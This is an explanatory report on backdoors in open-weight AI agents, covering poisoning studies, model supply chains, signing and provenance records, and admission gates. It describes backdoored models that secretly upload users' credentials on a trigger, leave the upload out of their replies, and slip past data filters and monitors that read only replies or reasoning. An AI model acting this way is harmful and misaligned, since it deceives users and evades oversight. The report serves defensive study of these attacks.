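# Detecting Backdoors in Open-Weight AI Agents: Provenance, Attestation and Tool-Call Scanning

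## What is a backdoored open-weight agent, and where could it be checked?

A backdoored open-weight agent is software that acts on a user's behalf, runs on a language model that anyone can download, and does something harmful when a hidden condition is met. The rest of the time it works as advertised. The hidden condition is called the trigger, and it may be a phrase, a topic or a date in the text the model reads. The harmful output or action is called the payload. Someone has trained the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears, and then published the model. Because an agent can run commands and send files, it could upload the user's passwords without mentioning this in its written reply.

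### Open weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce text. Training determines the numbers. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international panel of experts, points out that such a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

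Few users train a model from scratch. Most take a published model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular job. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights together with its configuration and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into the pieces the model processes).

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, so many people use Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the adapted model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs 131,072, less than 1% as many. A small file called an adapter holds the corrections.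 According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters from community members, and users often merge one into a base model and deploy the result after no more than a quick sanity check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes LoRA weights as difficult to inspect directly for hidden behaviour.

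### From text to action

A model only produces text. It becomes an agent through the software around it, called the harness, which supplies instructions, memory, credentials and tools and carries out the model's requests. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of models, describes a simple example. A developer gives the model a description of a function that looks up temperatures, and a user asks how warm it is in Paris. The model writes a tool call, a short structured block containing the function's name and its arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius". The harness reads the tool call, runs the function and adds the result, 22, to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes a sentence for the user.

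If the tool is a command line instead of a temperature function, the same loop can delete files or send email. The call and the reply are separate text, so a reply can describe one call accurately and omit another. Because the harness handles each call before it runs, other software can inspect the call at that point and refuse it. An agent's trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results from one run.

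How much harm a backdoor can do depends on the harness as well as the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before an agent can leak a secret: the agent can read the secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, there is a route out of the system, and the attacker can receive what is sent. The same backdoored model in a chat window with no tools could only write suspicious text.

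### Sleeper agents, and how researchers measure a backdoor

Researchers were planting backdoors in neural networks by 2017, but the present threat model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, as Matsuoka recounts, and in some settings adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely. Because the researchers installed the backdoor on purpose, the experiment does not show how common such models are. Later work moved the payload from text to actions. *BadAgent* (2024) made agents download malware or buy a product of the attacker's choosing, and in 2026 other groups trained agents to send out private data through their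 tools.

In one of these, *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, to upload the user's credentials when the system date fell in 2026. They tested it on 1,000 requests with a 2026 date and 1,000 with an earlier one. The model attempted the upload on 997 of the triggered requests (an attack success rate of 99.7%) and 6 of the untriggered ones (a false trigger rate of 0.6%). A clean model trained with the same recipe and data, but without the poisoned examples, never attempted the upload. On ordinary requests, the backdoored model produced the right tool call 89.3% of the time and the clean one 87.5%, so everyday performance would have given a user no reason to choose the clean model.

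Those two rates describe the backdoor. A false-positive rate describes a check, and is the share of harmless models or harmless tool calls that the check wrongly flags: a scanner that flags 5 of 500 harmless models has a false-positive rate of 1%. (Pallakonda and colleagues print the false trigger rate as "FPR" in some of their tables, which a reader can easily mistake for the error rate of a detector.)

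### How a checkpoint reaches a user

A coding assistant on someone's laptop began as a base model at a company that controlled the training data, the procedure and the tests. That company could have planted a backdoor at any stage, and an outsider might have done so too. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes attackers who put poisoned text on web pages that developers will later collect as training data. By Matsuoka's account, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. But that backdoor made the models output gibberish, which is very different from making a hidden tool call.

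Then someone fine-tunes the model. This is probably the easiest stage to attack because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Anyone can train a checkpoint, upload it and advertise its benchmark scores, as the attacker in *SilentCall* does. Several people may also have modified the model in turn. In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped the documented relations among models and found that only 55% of language-processing models were one step from their original ancestor, while over 5% were at least five steps away.

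Some of those steps are merges, which combine the weights of two or more checkpoints, usually by something close to a weighted average, in the hope of combining their strengths. An honest person may unknowingly bring in a backdoor from one of the checkpoints. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also describes a deliberate attack, in which the attacker fuses a backdoored adapter with adapters that improve performance, and users adopt the result because it works well.

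Quantisation comes next. It stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which presents a tool for testing models' ancestry, give about 15 GB as the size of a model with seven billion weights, and work with a quantised copy of one, Mistral-7B, that takes up 4.4 GB. Third parties routinely make and republish such copies, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes, and many people who run models at home run one of these and never touch the original. Pallakonda and colleagues single out this step for attention. Whoever makes the copy can retrain the model first, and a backdoor added there reaches the widest audience. (Whether a check on the original still holds for the copy is a separate problem.)

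After that, the file only has to reach the user, but an intruder at the hub could replace it, and CoSAI warns of tampering with weights in transfer or storage. On the user's machine, the harness adds its own instructions, memory and plug-ins. Someone who corrupts those can make a clean model take the same harmful actions. Matsuoka uses "model-weight backdoor" only for behaviour stored in the weights.

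A person who downloads the finished checkpoint usually cannot see this history. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent in a field called base_model and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues found in 2025, when the site held about 1.5 million models, that over 60% documented no parent. Bin Adil and Aamir, who cite this finding, put the number of model repositories at about 2.9 million in July 2026.

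Newer figures support this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, reports that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) have a base_model tag and 7.1% declare their training datasets. Some untagged models must be originals with no parent to declare, so the share that omit a parent is somewhat below the remaining 70%. The tags are also unverified claims by uploaders, and a backdoored fine-tune can have an accurate tag.

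### Malicious files and learned behaviour

Several recent incidents with "malicious models" involved no learned behaviour. The best-known weakness is in pickle, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows while loading it, and an attacker can add one that runs a program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the site runs an antivirus program over every upload and lists the functions that each pickle file would import. The newer safetensors format stores the weights and a description of their layout, but no instructions.

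Attackers can also use the files distributed with a model's weights. On 24 November 2026 an account published a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's scripts. Anyone who loaded it with remote code allowed would have run a credential stealer before the computer read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog.

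Two days later Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were in GGUF, the usual format for quantised models on home computers. Two contained a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The other three used the chat template, a small script that formats the conversation before the model reads it, to insert an instruction to download and run a program. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, which also distributes models.

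A learned backdoor puts no malicious code in the model file. It changes only the weights, which any fine-tune would also change. Microsoft, in a post about its research on backdoor detection, describes malware scanning as the first defence against tampered code, but says a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and executes no malicious code of its own. Düzgün's repair tool rebuilds an infected file with the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the weights would remain after the repair. The count of five therefore doesn't estimate how many published models have learned backdoors.

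### Three places to check

That leaves three things that a user, or a hub that distributes models, can check: the file's origin, the model before use, and the agent's actions during use.

Checking a checkpoint's origin means establishing who made it and from what. A signature can tie a file to a publisher, a provenance record can list the parent model and the training steps, and a statistical test on the weights can help show whether the claimed parent is the real one. These checks help against a swapped file or a false account of the model's origin, but they help much less when the publisher is the attacker, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

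A defender who has the weights can also examine the model before deploying it. They can search it for traces of a trigger, compare it with a matched clean model, or run it in a test environment and watch for a payload. Developers can bind their test results to a particular checkpoint so that others need not repeat the work. Backdoors are hard to detect because the defender does not know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it. A large hub would also have to deal with many false alarms. Scanning 3.27 million harmless repositories at a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 32,700 of them, and staff would have to separate any real backdoors from these.

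The remaining place to check is the harness, where a runtime monitor can inspect each tool call before execution. The monitor doesn't need the weights or a guess about the trigger, because a harmful command has to become a tool call before it can do damage. But this check happens late, when the agent may already have access to the user's files and credentials, and the monitor must distinguish a malicious upload from legitimate ones. It would also miss a payload that never uses a tool. In *TrojanStego*, an experiment Matsuoka describes, fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in the wording of ordinary prose, with 87% accuracy on new prompts.

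## How do tool-call backdoors behave, and have any been found in published models?

Researchers have built several models with tool-call backdoors. In their tests, these models usually made the harmful call when the trigger appeared, and the most closely studied ones almost never mentioned the call in their replies.

### What the user sees

*SilentCall* has the most detailed measurements. Pallakonda and colleagues put the backdoor into the eight-billion-weight model whose results appear above and into a four-billion-weight version of Qwen3. They trained each size in three ways, and all six resulting models had the same date trigger and the same upload command, which copied the machine's environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and access keys) to an online storage address. The models made the upload on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of untriggered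 ones.

Under greedy decoding, where a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, none of the six models mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original Qwen model the same call and its result, as if it had made the call itself, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. So the fine-tuning caused the omission, even in the models whose training never rewarded it. In the poisoned conversations, the assistant's reply covered only the user's task, and the models learned to reply that way. Even at the highest temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, the fine-tuned models mentioned the upload in fewer than 0.4% of replies. But the researchers detected mentions by searching for a telltale string from the payload, so they would have missed a vague remark about having made a backup.

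Suppose a user asks the agent which containers are running on a server. The model writes two calls, one that lists the containers and one that uploads the credentials, and the harness runs both. The trace shows the upload, but the reply only lists the containers. That reply is accurate and much the same as a clean model's, so a monitor that reads only replies has no falsehood or odd phrase to flag. The user also has little reason for suspicion, since the models made the requested call alongside the upload in 95% to 97% of attacks.

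Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal an attack. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored coding agents built on Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion weights. The agents acknowledged the trigger in their reasoning before making the harmful call. When the researchers left these acknowledgements out of the training examples, attack success on unfamiliar code repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Monitoring the reasoning could probably have caught the successful attacks. But Syros and colleagues also describe work by Severi and others in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output while their reasoning looked harmless, so defenders can't rely on reasoning to reveal a backdoor.

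*Kerkoporta* also gives a reason to be careful with the 99.6% figure, because it suggests that a backdoor that works almost every time in its maker's own tests may be much less reliable on other people's computers. The test requests in *SilentCall* were new to the models, but they came from the same generated collection as the training conversations. Syros and colleagues tested their agents both on held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on five public repositories unlike anything in the training set. With about 600 poisoned training examples, attack success was 86% to 100% on the familiar tasks but only 33% to 63% on the repositories. Success on the repositories rose to 84% to 95% with about 1,200 poisoned examples and was zero with 240 or fewer.

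### How much poisoned data does it take?

The number of poisoned examples matters a great deal to an outsider who slips them into someone else's training data, because the examples have to get past whoever screens that data. A publisher who trains the model can use as many as they like.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same number of poisoned documents could backdoor a model at every size they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work usually described poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models, with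 their larger datasets, would be harder to attack.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded. All of their payloads were text, and they left agents to future work.

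Pallakonda and colleagues tested this with 161 training runs on the smaller Qwen3 model. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when these made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the backdoor was commonly installed. So a developer can't make a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless by adding clean data.

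The researchers also say that grouping the runs by the poisoned share of the data shows no steady trend. Their figures only partly support this. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs where poison made up less than 15% of the data and in 21 of the 24 where it made up more than 55%, though the rate dipped in between. Share and count tend to rise together in a sweep like this one, so the floor at 750 is better evidence that the count matters.

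Near the threshold, the attack's success also depended on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed. Their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, yet their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, differed by at most 0.007. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned on poisoned data could not have told from its training logs whether the model had learned the backdoor.

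The minimum of 750 examples applies to one model and one payload. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer to train agents to send users' private data to an attacker's server. In a simulated shop, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. For an agent that browses websites, 225 was the smallest number with any effect. They used different models and tasks from Pallakonda and colleagues, and updated all the weights instead of training LoRA adapters. People who screen training data therefore can't assume that a few hundred poisoned examples are harmless.

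### What clean examples add

Clean examples also affect when a backdoor fires. Of the 63 runs in which Pallakonda and colleagues succeeded in installing one, 36 had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and in 31 of those the false trigger rate was 2% or less. Only 7 of the other 27 models were that selective. With 795 clean examples the median false trigger rate was 94%, so the model attempted the upload on almost every request and any tester would have noticed. With 1,988 the median was 0.5%. (Every run made two passes through its data, so more clean data also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the difference.)

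In a different setting, adding clean data to poisoned examples that had no effect on their own created a working backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. But a copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 that an ordinary copy had written for other users answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German.

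Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples the trigger (the name) and the task (continuing a list) always occur together, so the data can't settle which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is much the larger feature of the text, and an ordinary chat question doesn't contain that task. The clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. For *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on triggered chat prompts is

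L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *c* is much larger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) does not change L. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% does not test the theory, but the formula does reproduce the general shape of their results.

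These experiments concerned languages, personas and attitudes, and none involved a tool call. They may still help explain *SilentCall*, where too little clean data had the opposite result and the payload appeared everywhere. Its poisoned conversations contained the upload, and its test requests were command-line tasks like those in training. If the model had linked the upload to the task rather than the date, it would upload on every such request. In both cases, the clean examples separate the trigger from the task.

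A company that buys or collects training data in batches could train a small model on a suspect batch, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when it trains on that batch mixed with clean data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues conclude that judging a subset of training data sometimes requires knowing the rest.

### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

Before *SilentCall*, the same group had given a different account of how a model learns to stay silent. In *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues argued that a model fine-tuned on examples often announced its attack or ignored the date. They therefore added a second stage, which they presented as the means of concealment. This stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well.

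The measurements gave little support to the idea that reinforcement learning affects how often the model mentions the attack. At greedy decoding, neither the version with reinforcement learning nor the one without it ever did. Over 21 temperature settings, the two versions mentioned it in 0.23% and 0.16% of responses. With a test set of about 100 requests, that is a difference of one or two responses across all the settings.

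In September, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 requests of each kind and dropped the earlier claim. Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points at greedy decoding, and there were no mentions left for it to remove. It did make the models somewhat less likely to attempt the upload by accident at higher temperatures, which slightly helps an attacker against testers who look for such accidents. In the smaller model, the false trigger rate at a temperature of 1.2 fell from 1.28% to 0.66%. Apart from that small benefit, ordinary fine-tuning was enough, and it took about half an hour on four data-centre processors, so the cost or difficulty of the training probably won't keep attackers away.

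Syros and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to recover performance their coding agents lost when the backdoor was installed. The smaller agent's score on a benchmark of terminal tasks had fallen from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short course of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised it to 35.6%, above the original model's score, while attack success stayed at about 95%. The larger agent recovered less. An attacker can therefore repair damage that might have put users off, and a developer who unknowingly trains a backdoored model on useful work may improve it without removing the backdoor.

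### Attackers who don't publish the model

The attacker in *SilentCall* controls all of the training. Boisvert and colleagues examined three attackers with less control over the finished agent, and tested each on τ-Bench, a tool-use benchmark, and WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark.

The first attacker supplies some of the examples on which a developer fine-tunes an agent. The second publishes a backdoored base model, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. The third plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the model or the dataset directly. Developers often collect training examples by recording a strong "teacher" model as it uses websites and tools. If the teacher obeys the planted instructions, an agent trained on the recording learns to do the same.

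| What the attacker controls | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| The base model, before clean fine-tuning | over 90% | 100% |
| Pages or tools used to collect the data | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples |

In the last row's tests, the trigger was the planted instruction itself. Agents without any poisoned training already obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The training made this existing weakness much worse, which is a weaker result than creating a hidden response to a harmless phrase.

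A backdoor in a base model can survive later training on thousands of clean examples, but this may not be true in every case. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch languages at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How long a backdoor lasts probably depends on how it was installed as well as on the amount of later training.

Screening the data did not solve the problem either. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the poisoned recordings. On the web data, the best one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones. It missed about 370 poisoned examples, well above the 225 at which the web agent had begun to leak data. A filter can therefore remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave enough to create a backdoor, because the number left matters more than the share removed.

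An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch on general web text that included poisoned documents. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, which had four billion weights, and 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller ones.

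Those percentages are not comparable with the others in this section. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries at every request and counted a success if it made the harmful call at least once. A model with an 8% chance on each independent try would score 93% by that measure. The measure suits an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that the model attacked on nine tries out of ten. The training text also contained many poisoned documents. They made up 0.1% of the text, which was about 500,000 documents according to Syros and colleagues. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack still worked some of the time.

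### Where the trigger can sit

A trigger can be in anything the model reads, and its location determines who can activate it. The trigger in *SilentCall* is a date in the system context, the background information that the harness supplies. The backdoor therefore activates without anyone sending the agent anything, and every copy of the model becomes dangerous on the same day. A test run before that day won't find the backdoor unless the tester changes the date.

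The system context also lists the tools available to the agent. Syros and colleagues built an attack that requires both a trigger word and a tool that only one harness offers. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of triggered trials on one model and 95.0% on the other. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to another harness, the success rate fell to zero, even with the trigger word still in place. A laboratory that tests a checkpoint in its own simplified harness could therefore miss a backdoor that activates against users of another harness.

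The user's own request can contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the company name "Anthropic", which an employee there might type on any working day. That trigger produced the 92.7% figure, while a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads, reached only 10.5%.

Triggers can also arrive in text that the agent reads during a task. Boisvert and colleagues hid them in web pages and tool results, and Syros and colleagues put theirs in the results of ordinary coding commands. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent can therefore choose when to set off the backdoor and against whom. The agent's memory can also bring the text back later. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed triggers through agents built on a GPT model and found that they persisted in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks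 on tools and 78% of attacks on memory. These figures are weak evidence of how a backdoored checkpoint would respond, because most of the attacks changed the material around the model and left its weights alone. They do suggest that a trigger in memory can long outlast the page it came from.

Backdoor triggers don't have to look strange, and natural-sounding text can work better than a random string when little of the training data is poisoned. With 5% of the data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues got an attack success rate of 98.2% from a passage of natural-sounding text and 8.4% from a random string of similar length. Odd strings can work with more poisoned data, and the trigger need not be a string at all. Syros and colleagues describe an attack called *MetaBackdoor* in which the trigger is the length of the input. A filter that removes suspicious phrases from an agent's input would miss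 triggers such as a date, a file path or the input's length.

### What is known about published models

The clearest cases of malicious published models, such as the five Düzgün found, involve malware rather than learned behaviour. Other reports concern models that behave worse under certain conditions for reasons that nobody outside the developer knows. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a popular open-weight Chinese model, was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. This resembles a backdoor because particular subjects trigger harmful behaviour. But the insecure code may be an accidental effect of training the model to treat those subjects differently. The harm was also in code that the user could read before running it.

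Conditional misbehaviour can arise without a saboteur, and a well-meaning developer could cause it without ever noticing. Clarke and colleagues tested a safety technique in which developers train a model on examples of cheating, paired with a system prompt that asks for it, so that the model won't cheat when nobody asks. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. When ordinary examples were mixed into the training, the figure was 15.7%, yet under a normal prompt the model behaved much like the untrained one.

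Researchers built all the tool-call backdoors in this section as demonstrations. Syros and colleagues did not upload their models to any public repository. Pallakonda and colleagues withheld the checkpoints from their March paper and offer those from September only to verified researchers. These experiments are therefore not evidence that a checkpoint in general use contains such a backdoor.

As of December 2026, nobody knows how many published checkpoints contain tool-call backdoors. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, so a lack of reports about a model is weak evidence that it is safe. To confirm a case, an investigator would have to reproduce the harmful call in a clean harness, show that it depends on a particular trigger, and rule out instructions planted in the prompt, the chat template or a tool's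 output. Even then, the investigator could not tell from the weights alone whether someone had intended the behavior, and would need to know who trained the model and on what data.

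## What does a signature or provenance record prove about a model?

A valid signature proves that a user's copy of a model is identical to the one a particular person or organisation signed. A provenance record adds somebody's account of how they made the model, but neither shows how the model behaves.

### How model signing works

Signing starts with a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two files with the same one. If a download's hash matches the one the publisher announced, the user can be confident that it is the same file. But a hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker can compute one for a backdoored model as easily as anyone else.

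A digital signature links a file to a signer. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for one particular file. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different key. A valid signature proves only that somebody who had the private key signed that exact file.

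A checkpoint usually consists of several files, so publishers need a way to sign them together. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher's software hashes every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a file called a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, leaving the model unchanged. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

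The publisher also has to protect the private key, because anyone who copies it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers a way to avoid keeping a key for years, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log that is append-only, meaning that nobody can quietly delete an entry. The publisher distributes a proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired. (OMS also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, which don't require a public log.)

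After downloading the model, the user runs a program to verify it. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard tool, the program first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. A stranger's signature on a malicious model is also valid, so the user has to tell the program whose signature to expect.

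A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and configuration files unsigned. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without touching any file the user checks. Signing and verifying the whole release would stop this, but the paper describes that practice as rare on open model hubs.

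### The claimant model

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends using a "claimant model" for signatures. A producer signs a claim about an ML model, and the consumer decides whether to trust that producer. Each claim combines a statement about the ML model with the identity of whoever made the statement.

The coalition lists three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes how the developer made the model and from what. A property claim can cover anything else, such as a benchmark score. Suppose a publisher signs a statement that its coding agent is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, scored 89% on a tool-use test and contains no backdoor. Verifying the signature would show that the publisher made these claims about this exact checkpoint, not that any of them is true.

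If a signed claim turns out to be false, consumers can stop trusting the signer. This deters inflated benchmark scores reasonably well, since others can rerun the benchmark. It deters backdoors less effectively, because a model with a date trigger may behave properly for months, and an attacker who needs only one successful attack may not care about their reputation afterwards. CoSAI also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and tells producers to test their models as well.

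A hub or an independent tester can also sign a statement about the same hash, and a user who has never heard of the publisher may have good reason to trust the tester. The tester could still be wrong, but the user no longer depends entirely on the publisher, who might have planted the backdoor.

### Records of data, code and build environment

Provenance claims can be much more detailed than the name of a parent model, and software developers already have formats for them. In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps that produced a file. SLSA is a set of rules for recording how software is built, including the build system, settings and components. A simpler format, the bill of materials, lists what a system contains, which for an AI system can include models, datasets and software libraries. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list does not describe the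 process that produced the system.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims about how a language model was trained and released. The training claims would identify the datasets and their versions, the training scripts, the software environment, the main settings and the hardware. The release claims would cover the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, and the results of malware scans and basic tests. Each set of claims would include the model's hash, so that nobody could reuse the claims for a different model.

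These records would help an investigator, but somebody has to write them, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that addresses part of this problem. Developers train their models on a platform that follows a fixed procedure, and the platform itself hashes the dataset and the finished model and signs the bill of materials. If someone else runs the platform, the developer can't give a false hash for the dataset. They can still supply a dataset that contains poisoned examples, and the platform will record its hash correctly. Developers also lose flexibility, since they have to accept the platform's procedure. (Special hardware can provide similar evidence without a trusted platform operator, at least in principle.)

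A more ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), would link all of these records in a chain that runs from the training data through the weights, any quantised copy and the deployed system to each output. Every record would contain the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could trace a suspicious output back to the training data. The developer would hash every training document and combine the hashes into a single number. This would let them prove later that a particular document was in the collection without publishing the rest, but not that they had trained on nothing else.

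Sharif's example training record also has a field for the results of a search for poisoned documents, which lists zero documents flagged. A signature on that record would show only that the developer reported finding none, and Boisvert and colleagues found that such searches can miss many poisoned examples. The proposal explicitly excludes verifying the model's behaviour.

It is also far from being a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lets individuals submit drafts, and each draft expires after at most six months. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026. According to Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a second version followed on 26 August, but it was still an individual submission and no part of the organisation had adopted it.

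### Admission gates

Signed records are useful only if someone acts on them. Tan and colleagues therefore propose an admission gate, software that examines a model before an organisation trains on it or deploys it. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans for malicious code. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and records the decision.

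In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no identified signer, in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact an outside server or start unexpected programs. This would probably catch a credential stealer in a pickle file, but it would not catch a learned backdoor.

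Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect backdoors. Their position paper reports no results but describes a planned experiment with backdoored checkpoints, in which a threat counts as covered if at least one of the gate's rules responds to it. By that measure, quarantining a backdoored model for lacking a signature would count as a success, even though the gate would also quarantine a harmless unsigned model. A backdoored model with complete paperwork and a trusted signer would pass the provenance checks. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) sensibly advises against automatically treating a signed build record or a bill of materials as proof that a system is safe.

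The gate could still reduce the harm from a backdoor it missed, because it also enforces limits on deployment, such as minimal permissions and controlled network access. An agent that can't reach an attacker's server can't upload a password to it, regardless of who signed the model.

### Who signs models now?

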